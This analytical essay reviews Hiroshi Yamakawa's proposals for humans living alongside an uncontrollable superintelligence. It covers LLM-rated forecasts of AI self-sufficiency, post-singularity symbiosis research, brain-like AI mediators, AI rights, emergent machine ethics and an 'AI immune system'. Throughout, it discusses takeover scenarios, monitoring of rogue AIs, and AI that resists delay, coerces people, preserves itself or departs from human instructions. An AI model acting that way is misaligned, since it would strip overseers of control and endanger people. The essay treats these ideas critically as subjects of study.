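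Many people who write about superintelligence do not expect a soft landing. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the view that an AI beyond human control would eventually divert resources away from human use, almost certainly ending human civilisation. The soft landing offers little protection against this, because it depends on the continued goodwill of rulers who no longer need people.

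### Whose survival counts

The case for handing over power depends on valuing life in a broad sense. Yamakawa and Matsuo write that if information about humans and life on Earth reaches the future, "we have achieved our goal". By that standard, a future in which machines thrive across the galaxy and keep a good record of human culture would count as a success even if humans had long been extinct.

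Someone who cares mainly about human survival has to ask a further question. Assuming that people wouldn't outlive the digital society that supports them:

P(people survive) = P(digital society lasts) × P(it protects people, if it lasts)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the digital society has a 90% chance of lasting and, if it lasts, a 30% chance of protecting people. Humans would then have a 27% chance of surviving. If they had a 50% chance under their own rule, handing over power would be a mistake, even though life as a whole would be safer. A long-lasting digital society is therefore not enough to justify the handover, and the diagram addresses only whether that society would last.

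The support for the first premise is also weak. Life resists disorder by copying and repairing information, so Yamakawa and Matsuo take the survival of information as life's goal. They acknowledge that this reasoning is insufficient and adopt the goal partly because they see no promising alternative. Even if living things do act to preserve information, it doesn't follow that people should value its survival above their children.

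Yamakawa was interested in this wider goal before the 2023 paper. In 2017 he said, as a "very personal view", that "surviving intelligence" was worth preserving, and that existential risk would fall dramatically if humanity's purpose were to spread intelligence through space. The risk would fall partly because this purpose changes what counts as a loss. Four speakers in *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of opinions about AI risk, share this hope. They argue that machines could carry Earth's life and humanity's legacy into space because biological humans are too fragile.

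Yamakawa later shifted his emphasis to human survival. He and Matsuo withdrew the 2023 paper from a journal, and he reworked its first half into the 2024 conference paper. The new version drops the retirement of humanity and the soft landing, and concludes that a properly designed digital society could be a stable foundation for human society. This goal is more appealing, but the argument for it is incomplete. A digital society must be stable to support people for long, but a stable one could just as easily ignore them. The conference paper keeps the diagram without adding a reason to expect AI to help.

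The paper's forum version, *Sustainability of Digital Life Form Societies*, drew one comment, from a reader who wanted humanity's digital heirs to have fully human minds and emotions. The reader warned that harsh economic competition could make digital beings sacrifice their values for efficiency. This objection is serious because the plan keeps individuals active only while they are useful. A reader of a later proposal, *The Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto*, objected that people would have to solve alignment (making AI pursue the goals they intend) or control before they could coexist as equals with superintelligence. Another reader replied that the manifesto implies more work on both and doesn't require equality.

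The warning about control does not depend on the broad view of life. If people will lose control whatever they choose, even those who care only about humans have reason to prepare. How long people have to prepare depends partly on how long AI will need humans.

### How long AI would need people

AI software runs on computers, which need electricity, spare parts and chip factories. In *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI*, Yamakawa (2024) tried to estimate when AI could provide these for itself. He asked ChatGPT what AI and robots would need to last without human help, then used further dialogue and his own knowledge to expand its answer into a list of 21 "self-sustaining technologies". The list has seven technologies for hardware (including self-repair and self-replication), three for energy and other resources, two for recognition and sensing, four for learning, and five for communication and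 ethics.

Language models then rated how hard each technology would be to achieve, from 1 to 5 in half steps. Level 1 means a few months to several years, level 2 up to a decade, level 3 a few decades, level 4 several decades to a century, and level 5 more than a century. The four conditions for each rating were people on site, remote human support, no human support on Earth, and no human support in space. For the space condition, Yamakawa assumed people had already solved the basic problems of building a facility there.

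He reports five runs, two with ChatGPT 4, one with ChatGPT 3.5 and two with Google's Gemini. Four gave broadly similar results:

| Human support | Estimated time in the four similar runs |
|---|---|
| Full, on site | Several decades, longer for ethics |
| Remote | Just under a century for many technologies |
| None, on Earth | Two runs: a century or more for many technologies. Two runs: several decades to a century for all except self-replication and ethics |
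| None, in space | More than a century |

Yamakawa concludes that with current technology and no human help, AI would probably need more than 100 years to become fully independent, mainly because of the hardware. Human help could shorten this considerably.

The fifth run, the second with Gemini, reversed the order, with full human support as the hardest condition and space without people as the easiest. Most technologies in the space condition scored 2.5, which Yamakawa reads as a few decades. He and Gemini came up with reasons this might be right: space has plentiful solar energy, a more stable environment, no human regulations, and little risk that a failed experiment would hurt anyone.

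A simpler explanation is that Gemini made a mistake. It still rated self-replication and ethics as hard, so it may have understood the scale but put the four conditions in the wrong order. A language model can produce plausible reasons for almost any answer, so Gemini's explanations are little help in deciding whether it made a mistake. Yamakawa could have repeated the run many times to see how often the order reversed. There are only two Gemini runs and they disagree completely, so the choice of run matters more than the difference he was trying to measure.

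Agreement among the other four is weak evidence too, because the models learned from much of the same text and their answers are far from independent. ChatGPT's training data in the first run ended in September 2021, before the rapid advances in generative AI. The record also contains an error, since Yamakawa dates all five runs to 19 July 2023, months before Google released Gemini. He warns readers not to trust the predictions too much, but notes that human forecasts often lack clear logic as well. The ratings are best read as a summary of what people had written about these technologies by the early 2020s.

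The list may also exaggerate the delay. Human-style ethical judgement got the highest difficulty rating in the conditions without people, but an AI could keep its power stations running without such judgement. Self-replication is a much better reason to expect a long delay, because with current technology it requires chip factories. Yamakawa and Matsuo had already suggested that the first self-reproducing machine might be a life form as big as a factory.

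The figure of a century is also based on today's technology, but Yamakawa expects superintelligence within ten years. He points out that AI researchers could improve software quickly because the work doesn't need slow physical experiments. A superintelligence might also speed up hardware research, though it would still have to wait for mines, factories and tests.

Yamakawa thinks people have bargaining power as long as AI depends on their physical work. They can offer that work in exchange for knowledge and a better life, and they could prolong the arrangement by delaying the technologies that would make AI independent. He also warns that an AI that wants to survive may resist the delay or try to force people to work for it.

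AI's dependence on people will probably keep humans safe for less than a century. An AI that needs some people doesn't need all of them, and it may be able to pay those it needs. Companies already have commercial reasons to automate factories and power plants, so the estimate of several decades, which assumes full human support, is more relevant than the estimate for AI working alone. A country that held back its engineers to keep AI dependent on people would also have to persuade its rivals to do the same.

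## Proposals for humans and AI living together

If people may lose control of AI whatever they do, it makes sense to ask how they could live with it afterwards. Yamakawa calls research on this question Post-Singularity Symbiosis (PSS), where the "singularity" is the arrival of a superintelligence that comes to dominate the world. *Proposing the Post-Singularity Symbiotic Researches* defines PSS as the study of how humanity could adapt and survive in such a world while keeping its present values as far as possible.

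### Planning for a world without control

PSS starts from three assumptions. The first is that a superintelligence beyond human control will probably arrive, because the technology is advancing and would be difficult to halt. The second is that any superintelligence that lasts will try to preserve its software and the hardware it runs on. The third is that people should therefore look for ways to preserve their values as far as such a world allows. This third assumption is a large concession, because it accepts from the start that people may have to give up some of their values.

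Yamakawa divides the research into three areas and calls his list tentative:

| Area | Aim | Examples of topics |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence analysis | Understand its motives and behaviour | How values develop in simulated societies of AIs; what could make such a society unstable; when AI would stop needing people |
| Superintelligence guidance | Influence it in people's favour | Encouraging concern for all intelligent life; managing its early, unstable period; building AI go-betweens |
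| Human enhancement | Help people adapt | Finding purpose without work; decentralising society; settling in space |

Much of the guidance area is alignment work, which Yamakawa includes in PSS but doesn't expect to be enough. He calls PSS humanity's "last bastion of survival" and accepts that its results may go unused if someone finds a way to control superintelligence.

PSS is therefore a kind of insurance. Suppose, for illustration, that people have a 40% chance of losing control of AI, and that they are certain to survive if they keep control but have a 10% chance if they lose it. Their overall chance of survival is then 64%. If PSS research doubled the 10% to 20%, the total would rise to 68%. Alignment research could achieve the same total by cutting the chance of losing control from 40% to about 36%. PSS research is worth funding only if work done now can improve people's odds after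 they have lost control, and it is clear how this would happen for only a few of the topics on Yamakawa's list.

One of Yamakawa's suggestions would probably do harm. To make superintelligence more robust, he proposes that people might develop ways to attack it, such as switches that set off electromagnetic pulses worldwide, or might trick it into believing that they have kill switches. He warns that this could destroy trust. A bluff is also unlikely to work, because a superintelligence can read the paper that proposes it.

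Later that year, Yamakawa, Hayashi and Okamoto (2024) added the well-being of AI to the field's aims in *Toward the Post-Singularity Symbiosis Research*. A PSS workshop followed in March 2025 at the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI).

### A brain-like go-between

In *超知能と人類の架け橋としてのヒト脳型AI* ("Human-brain-like AI as a bridge between superintelligence and humanity"), Yamakawa (2024) returns to brain-inspired AI with a proposal centred on the well-being of AI. He argues that alignment research is limited because it treats superintelligence only as a tool. He thinks people would be safer if they recognised it as a holder of rights and built a good relationship with it on equal terms. In what he calls "mutual alignment", humans and superintelligence would respect each other's sovereignty and dignity, and both would adjust.

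He has both a moral and a practical reason for this. Advanced AI may react to its circumstances in a way that amounts to "feeling" pain or discomfort, at least in a cognitive sense, and he thinks it would be discrimination to deny such a being any standing. But an AI could react to damage without experiencing anything, so the moral case depends on whether AI has experiences, which nobody has settled. The practical case applies even to an AI that feels nothing, but only while the AI gains more from having rights than from taking what it wants by force.

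Rights for software would also be hard to define. An AI could, for example, copy itself a million times before an election. Yamakawa has suggested that people might have to treat a hundred copies as one unit.

He wants human-brain-like AI to act as the go-between because it could think as people do, but at close to the speed of a superintelligence. Its calculations would also correspond to activity in the brain, so people could interpret its mental states, including pain and empathy. Yamakawa calls this "brain-based interpretability" and gives the AI five possible roles:

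| Role | What the brain-like AI would do |
|---|---|
| Explainer | Simulate human thought and behaviour so that other superintelligences can understand people |
| Messenger | Explain to people what those superintelligences think and what their society has decided |
| Preserver | Carry on human culture, with human-like values and perhaps a virtual body |
| Successor | Live and develop as humanity's descendant |
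| Advocate | Argue in the society of superintelligences for people's survival and welfare |

This gives WBAI's engineering a second purpose, which it can achieve even if another project builds AGI first. Yamakawa assumes that any project might build the first AGI. He wants developers to be ready to convert the earliest systems into a human-brain-like form, so WBAI plans to publish its designs as soon as it can. The second purpose suits present conditions better than the original one, now that general-purpose models are far ahead. But the designs have to be ready before superintelligence arrives, and WBAI's researchers have so far tested software for only a small part of the brain. Yamakawa also doesn't explain how developers would convert a model whose internal layout is nothing like a brain's.

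The messenger is the most useful of the five roles, since AI trained on human writing may already understand people quite well, but it is also the hardest to fill. A human-like mind running a thousand times faster could read more in an hour, but might still be unable to follow an idea too complex for any human. People who can't understand the superintelligence also can't check the messenger's account of it. Brain-based interpretability would help if it could expose a lie, but only if WBAI's guesses about what each circuit does are right.

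### The hope that AI becomes benevolent

Even an honest go-between would achieve little if the superintelligence had no interest in human welfare. In *Proposing a Vision for the "Necessary Alliance for Intelligence Advancement"* (NAIA), Yamakawa (2025) therefore introduces the Benevolent Convergence Hypothesis, which holds that advanced AI may converge on benevolent values under certain conditions. These conditions concern the AI's environment, initial design and algorithms, but Yamakawa leaves specifying them to future research. Until someone does, the hypothesis is almost impossible to refute, because a defender could always blame the conditions if an AI turned out to be hostile.

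Yamakawa adopts the hypothesis because he thinks human efforts would be futile if benevolent convergence were impossible. This might be a reason to act as though convergence is possible, but it doesn't make convergence any more likely. Some efforts could also succeed even without convergence, because people could still halt AI development or find a way to control it. Yamakawa has acknowledged both possibilities.

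Yamakawa's account of the danger is more convincing. An AI might protect people because it needs them or because its ethics require it to. Its need will shrink as it learns to maintain its own hardware, while its ethics may take a long time to develop. If the need disappears first, the AI will for a time have neither reason to protect people. Yamakawa's priorities are therefore to make benevolent convergence happen sooner and to prevent human extinction until then.

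For the first, he proposes Emergent Machine Ethics (EME), in which AIs develop and revise their own ethical rules by interacting with one another and their surroundings. These rules needn't be based on human values. For the second, he relies on alignment, monitoring and a stable society. Stability matters because war could damage the infrastructure that AI depends on, and AI would then have less to lose by turning against people.

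Yamakawa proposes two kinds of rules to balance control and freedom. Basic safeguards, such as a ban on large-scale harm, would be non-negotiable, while higher-level ethics could evolve freely. He fears that tight restrictions would give an AI a reason to get around them, and that loose ones would let rogue AIs multiply. This arrangement is sensible while people can enforce the safeguards. Once they can't, the ban on large-scale harm would hold only if the AI remained committed to it. Developers would have to instill that lasting commitment beforehand, which is an alignment problem that may be harder if the rest of the AI's ethics can evolve.

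NAIA would be an international organisation that advanced AIs would trust more than any other human institution. It would have a governing council, with AIs as special advisers. A "Dynamic Adaptive Risk Gate" would widen or narrow each AI's permissions based on audit results. Another tool would estimate the risk of betrayal from factors such as the AI's autonomy, the monitoring in place and the stability of society. Yamakawa hasn't yet worked out how to collect the data or standardise the measurements.

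### What would count as evidence

Yamakawa, Rzepka and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Machine Ethics*, bring the hypothesis closer to something researchers can test. They want to know when "co-creative ethics", meaning norms that humans and AIs form together and that favour symbiosis, would be an evolutionarily stable strategy. This is a term from game theory for behaviour that a few individuals who act differently cannot displace once almost everyone has adopted it. A strategy S is stable against an alternative T if

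E(S, S) > E(T, S)

where E(S, S) is what an individual gains by playing S against another S-player, and E(T, S) is what it gains by playing T instead.

Suppose two AIs that cooperate gain 3 units each, but an AI that cheats a cooperator gains 5. Cheating then spreads. If the other AIs punish a cheater by taking away 4 units, it keeps only 1, and cooperation is stable. Now suppose each cooperator also uses 1 unit to protect people, which leaves it with 2. An AI that cooperates with other AIs but ignores people keeps all 3, so neglect of people spreads. People lose their protection, while the AIs continue to cooperate with one another. To prevent this, the AIs would have to punish neglect of people by more than 1 unit, and it isn't obvious what reason they would have to do so.

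Evidence that AIs learn to cooperate with one another would therefore not show that they would protect people. Simulations would provide better evidence if agents kept protecting a weaker group that gave them nothing, in many environments and even after selfish agents joined. Convergence would also be more plausible if real models treated weaker parties better as they became more capable, including when they believed nobody was watching. If more capable agents tended to drop partners they no longer needed, that would count against convergence.

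A theoretical result from 2025 counts against automatic convergence. Yusuke Hayashi and Koichi Takahashi, both officers of the AI Alignment Network (ALIGN), a Japanese association, proved that an ideal intelligent agent maximises its "empowerment", the range of actions open to it. According to ALIGN's *The 2nd Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report*, Hayashi concludes that such an AI would depart from human instructions and pursue its own aims. The result gives no reason to expect that intelligence alone will make an AI kind, though real systems may differ from the ideal agent, and an AI could sometimes widen its options by helping others.

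Hayashi also described simulations in which language models with opposing opinions talked to each other and their opinions moved towards neutral. This slightly supports the idea that AIs could reach shared norms, but those norms might not be good. Taichiro Endo, a co-author of the EME framework, is trying to move language models through the stages of moral development that psychologists describe in adults. By August 2025 the models had not reached the stage Endo was aiming for.

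*Open Opportunities in AI Safety, Alignment, and Ethics (AI SAE)* (2025) also uses evolutionary game theory to examine how ethical AI could survive competition from more ruthless systems. It suggests institutions and human augmentation as supports, but presents both as uncertain. Yamakawa, Rzepka and colleagues likewise call convergence in their own framework "a hope" and say that large-scale testing is still to come. Nobody has yet shown that AI will become benevolent towards people it doesn't need, and the theory gives some reason to doubt it.

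### The manifesto and its measures

Yamakawa presented these ideas publicly in *The Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto*, which he announced on 13 June 2025 at a technology event near Tokyo. Its single sentence says that the most promising route to a sustainable future is for humans, AIs and other intelligences to live in symbiosis, protect one another's well-being and avert catastrophe. Early signatories included the neural network theory pioneer Shunichi Amari, the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy and the science-fiction writer Satoshi Hase.

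A month later, Yamakawa presented four measures for putting the manifesto into practice, which AI Alignment Network's *The 1st Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report* (2025) lists. EME is one of them. The others are:

- **An AI immune system:** AIs that monitor other AIs and stop any that go rogue.
- **A mutual benefit treaty:** an international framework under which humans and AIs defend themselves jointly and run these systems worldwide.
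- **Resilient human organisations:** decentralised groups, trusted by AIs, that help lead the transition from human-led government to joint government and then to government led by AI.

The last stage is hard to reconcile with the "equal coexistence" that Yamakawa advocated when he launched the manifesto. He also suggests that friendly AIs could manage catastrophic technologies such as nuclear weapons. This could reduce the risk of humans destroying themselves, but people would need to be very sure that the AIs were friendly before handing over control of them.

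The immune system is the most developed of the measures. At the second dialogue, Yamakawa described it as a decentralised global network that would detect harmful AI activity and isolate it or shut it down. It should address dangers such as chain reactions, in which one agent's behaviour sets off others faster than people can respond. Kazuya Saginawa, head of the data-science company bitgrit, said his company already certifies who made an AI model and that nobody has tampered with it, and also uses human reviewers for audits. The panel also wanted simple reflexes, such as shutting down an AI within ten seconds if it uses abnormal amounts of computing power.

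False alarms would be a serious problem. Suppose 100 of a million agents are rogue. A detector that catches 99% of rogues and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would stop 99 rogues and about 10,000 harmless agents. A ten-second reflex leaves no time for a person to check. Mistakes might be tolerable if the system could restart the harmless agents easily, but not if those agents were running a hospital or a power grid.

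Saginawa asked who decides what counts as deviant in a society of AIs with different beliefs. Yamakawa replied that disputes over facts should settle as evidence accumulates, while disputes over values need higher-level rules that let different value systems coexist. Someone still has to choose those rules and decide which values they exclude. Hayashi's simulations suggest another weakness, because if language models drift towards each other's opinions when they talk, a guard that talks to a rogue AI might drift towards the rogue's.

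### Reception and activity since

The manifesto drew international press attention within a week. In *Make the robot your colleague, not overlord*, a June Bloomberg column that NDTV also published, Thorbecke (2025) reported "dozens of signatories" and a lot of interest among Japanese academics. Thorbecke's reaction was "Well, kumbaya", and she expected the industry to ignore the manifesto, but she welcomed it as a timely return to a neglected debate. She also called for more safety research outside the companies that sell AI.

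Yamakawa had told Nikkei Asia that people in Asia are more likely to see machines as peers. Thorbecke found some support for this in an Ipsos survey where 25% of Japanese respondents said that products using AI made them nervous, against 64% of Americans. The survey concerns today's products, though, and people who feel comfortable with AI are not necessarily safer from it. Nor is interest in symbiosis confined to Asia. A working group at an American research centre has considered whether the merging of organisms into new forms of life could be a model for relations with AI, according to Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans live symbiotically with AI?*

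Support grew slowly, and Yamakawa started the dialogues partly to win over people who were hesitating to sign. Speakers at the first dialogue attributed this reluctance to instinctive fear, a human-centred outlook in Christian cultures, and the position of AI company staff, whose employers describe AI as a tool. They also noted that people who expect AI to overtake humans very quickly find symbiosis unrealistic. Better publicity won't resolve this last objection, which is about how AI will develop.

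Hitoshi Matsubara, an AI researcher and early signatory, argued at the same event that AI can be both a tool and a partner. Shogi programs now beat every human, yet the champion Sota Fujii trains with them and the professional game is thriving. But people fully control shogi programs, so the example is little evidence of how they would live with an AI they can't control.

The series reached its fourth event in December 2025. On 1 January 2026, AI Alignment Network (2026) launched an Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter, chaired by Yamakawa, to organise the movement's work. The chapter's mission was still undecided. Later that month, an AAAI workshop in Singapore brought EME researchers together with specialists in formal methods, who specify ethical rules and verify that machines follow them. The workshop accepted 11 of 23 submissions (Yamakawa, Slavkovik and colleagues, 2026, *Preface for The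 Machine Ethics Workshop*).

### Does coexistence require control first?

The main objection to the manifesto is still the forum reader's point that people would have to solve alignment or control first. The reader who replied said that coexistence need not be equal, and that the manifesto is meant to find ways people could keep some part of a good life if control fails. This reader had in mind a superintelligence that is neither fully aligned nor fully misaligned, and hoped to avoid s-risks (outcomes involving suffering on a vast scale).

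The disagreement is about how likely this middle case is and how well people would fare in it. An AI that cared about people only slightly might still keep them alive if doing so took very few resources. But partial alignment could also be worse than none, because an AI that valued human lives but not human happiness might keep people alive in misery. The reply is a good defence of preparing for the middle case, but it doesn't justify the manifesto's larger promise that humans and AIs will protect each other's well-being, since people would have no way to make a superintelligence do its part.

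Yamakawa, Rzepka and colleagues argue that control can't work in the long run because human supervision can't keep up with AI's abilities, values fixed in advance can't follow changes in what people want, and nobody can control the collective behaviour of many interacting agents. The second argument is the weakest, because developers could try to build AI that defers to people's current wishes instead of fixed values. The other two are serious problems for control, but also for EME, whose creators have to judge whether a superintelligence's ethics are sound and predict what many interacting agents will do.

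If people can't force AI to treat them well, they might still earn good treatment by being useful to it. At the first dialogue, someone asked Yamakawa what humans could offer AI. He answered that biological societies have developed robustness and redundancy over a very long time, which AI has never had, and that AI could use them as a reference. His PSS paper adds human labour, culture as a source for AI's ethics, and records of human games like those that helped train the Go program AlphaGo.

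Most of these would be valuable only for a time. Once an AI has studied a game record or a culture, it can keep the data without the people. Robustness is a better answer because living societies continue to adapt to surprises that no archive contains. Even so, a superintelligence might keep only a few thousand people for this purpose.

HiroHamada (2026) gives a similar warning about symbiosis in nature in the slides *共生概念の整理と AIアライメントの構想* ("Sorting out concepts of symbiosis and a vision for AI alignment"). Symbiosis depends on partners being able to detect and punish cheating, and it can turn into parasitism. Many plants feed fungi on their roots in return for phosphorus. When the soil is already rich in phosphorus, the plant gains less from the exchange, and the fungus becomes more like a parasite. By analogy, a self-sufficient AI would gain less from its exchange with people, and people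 would become more like parasites.
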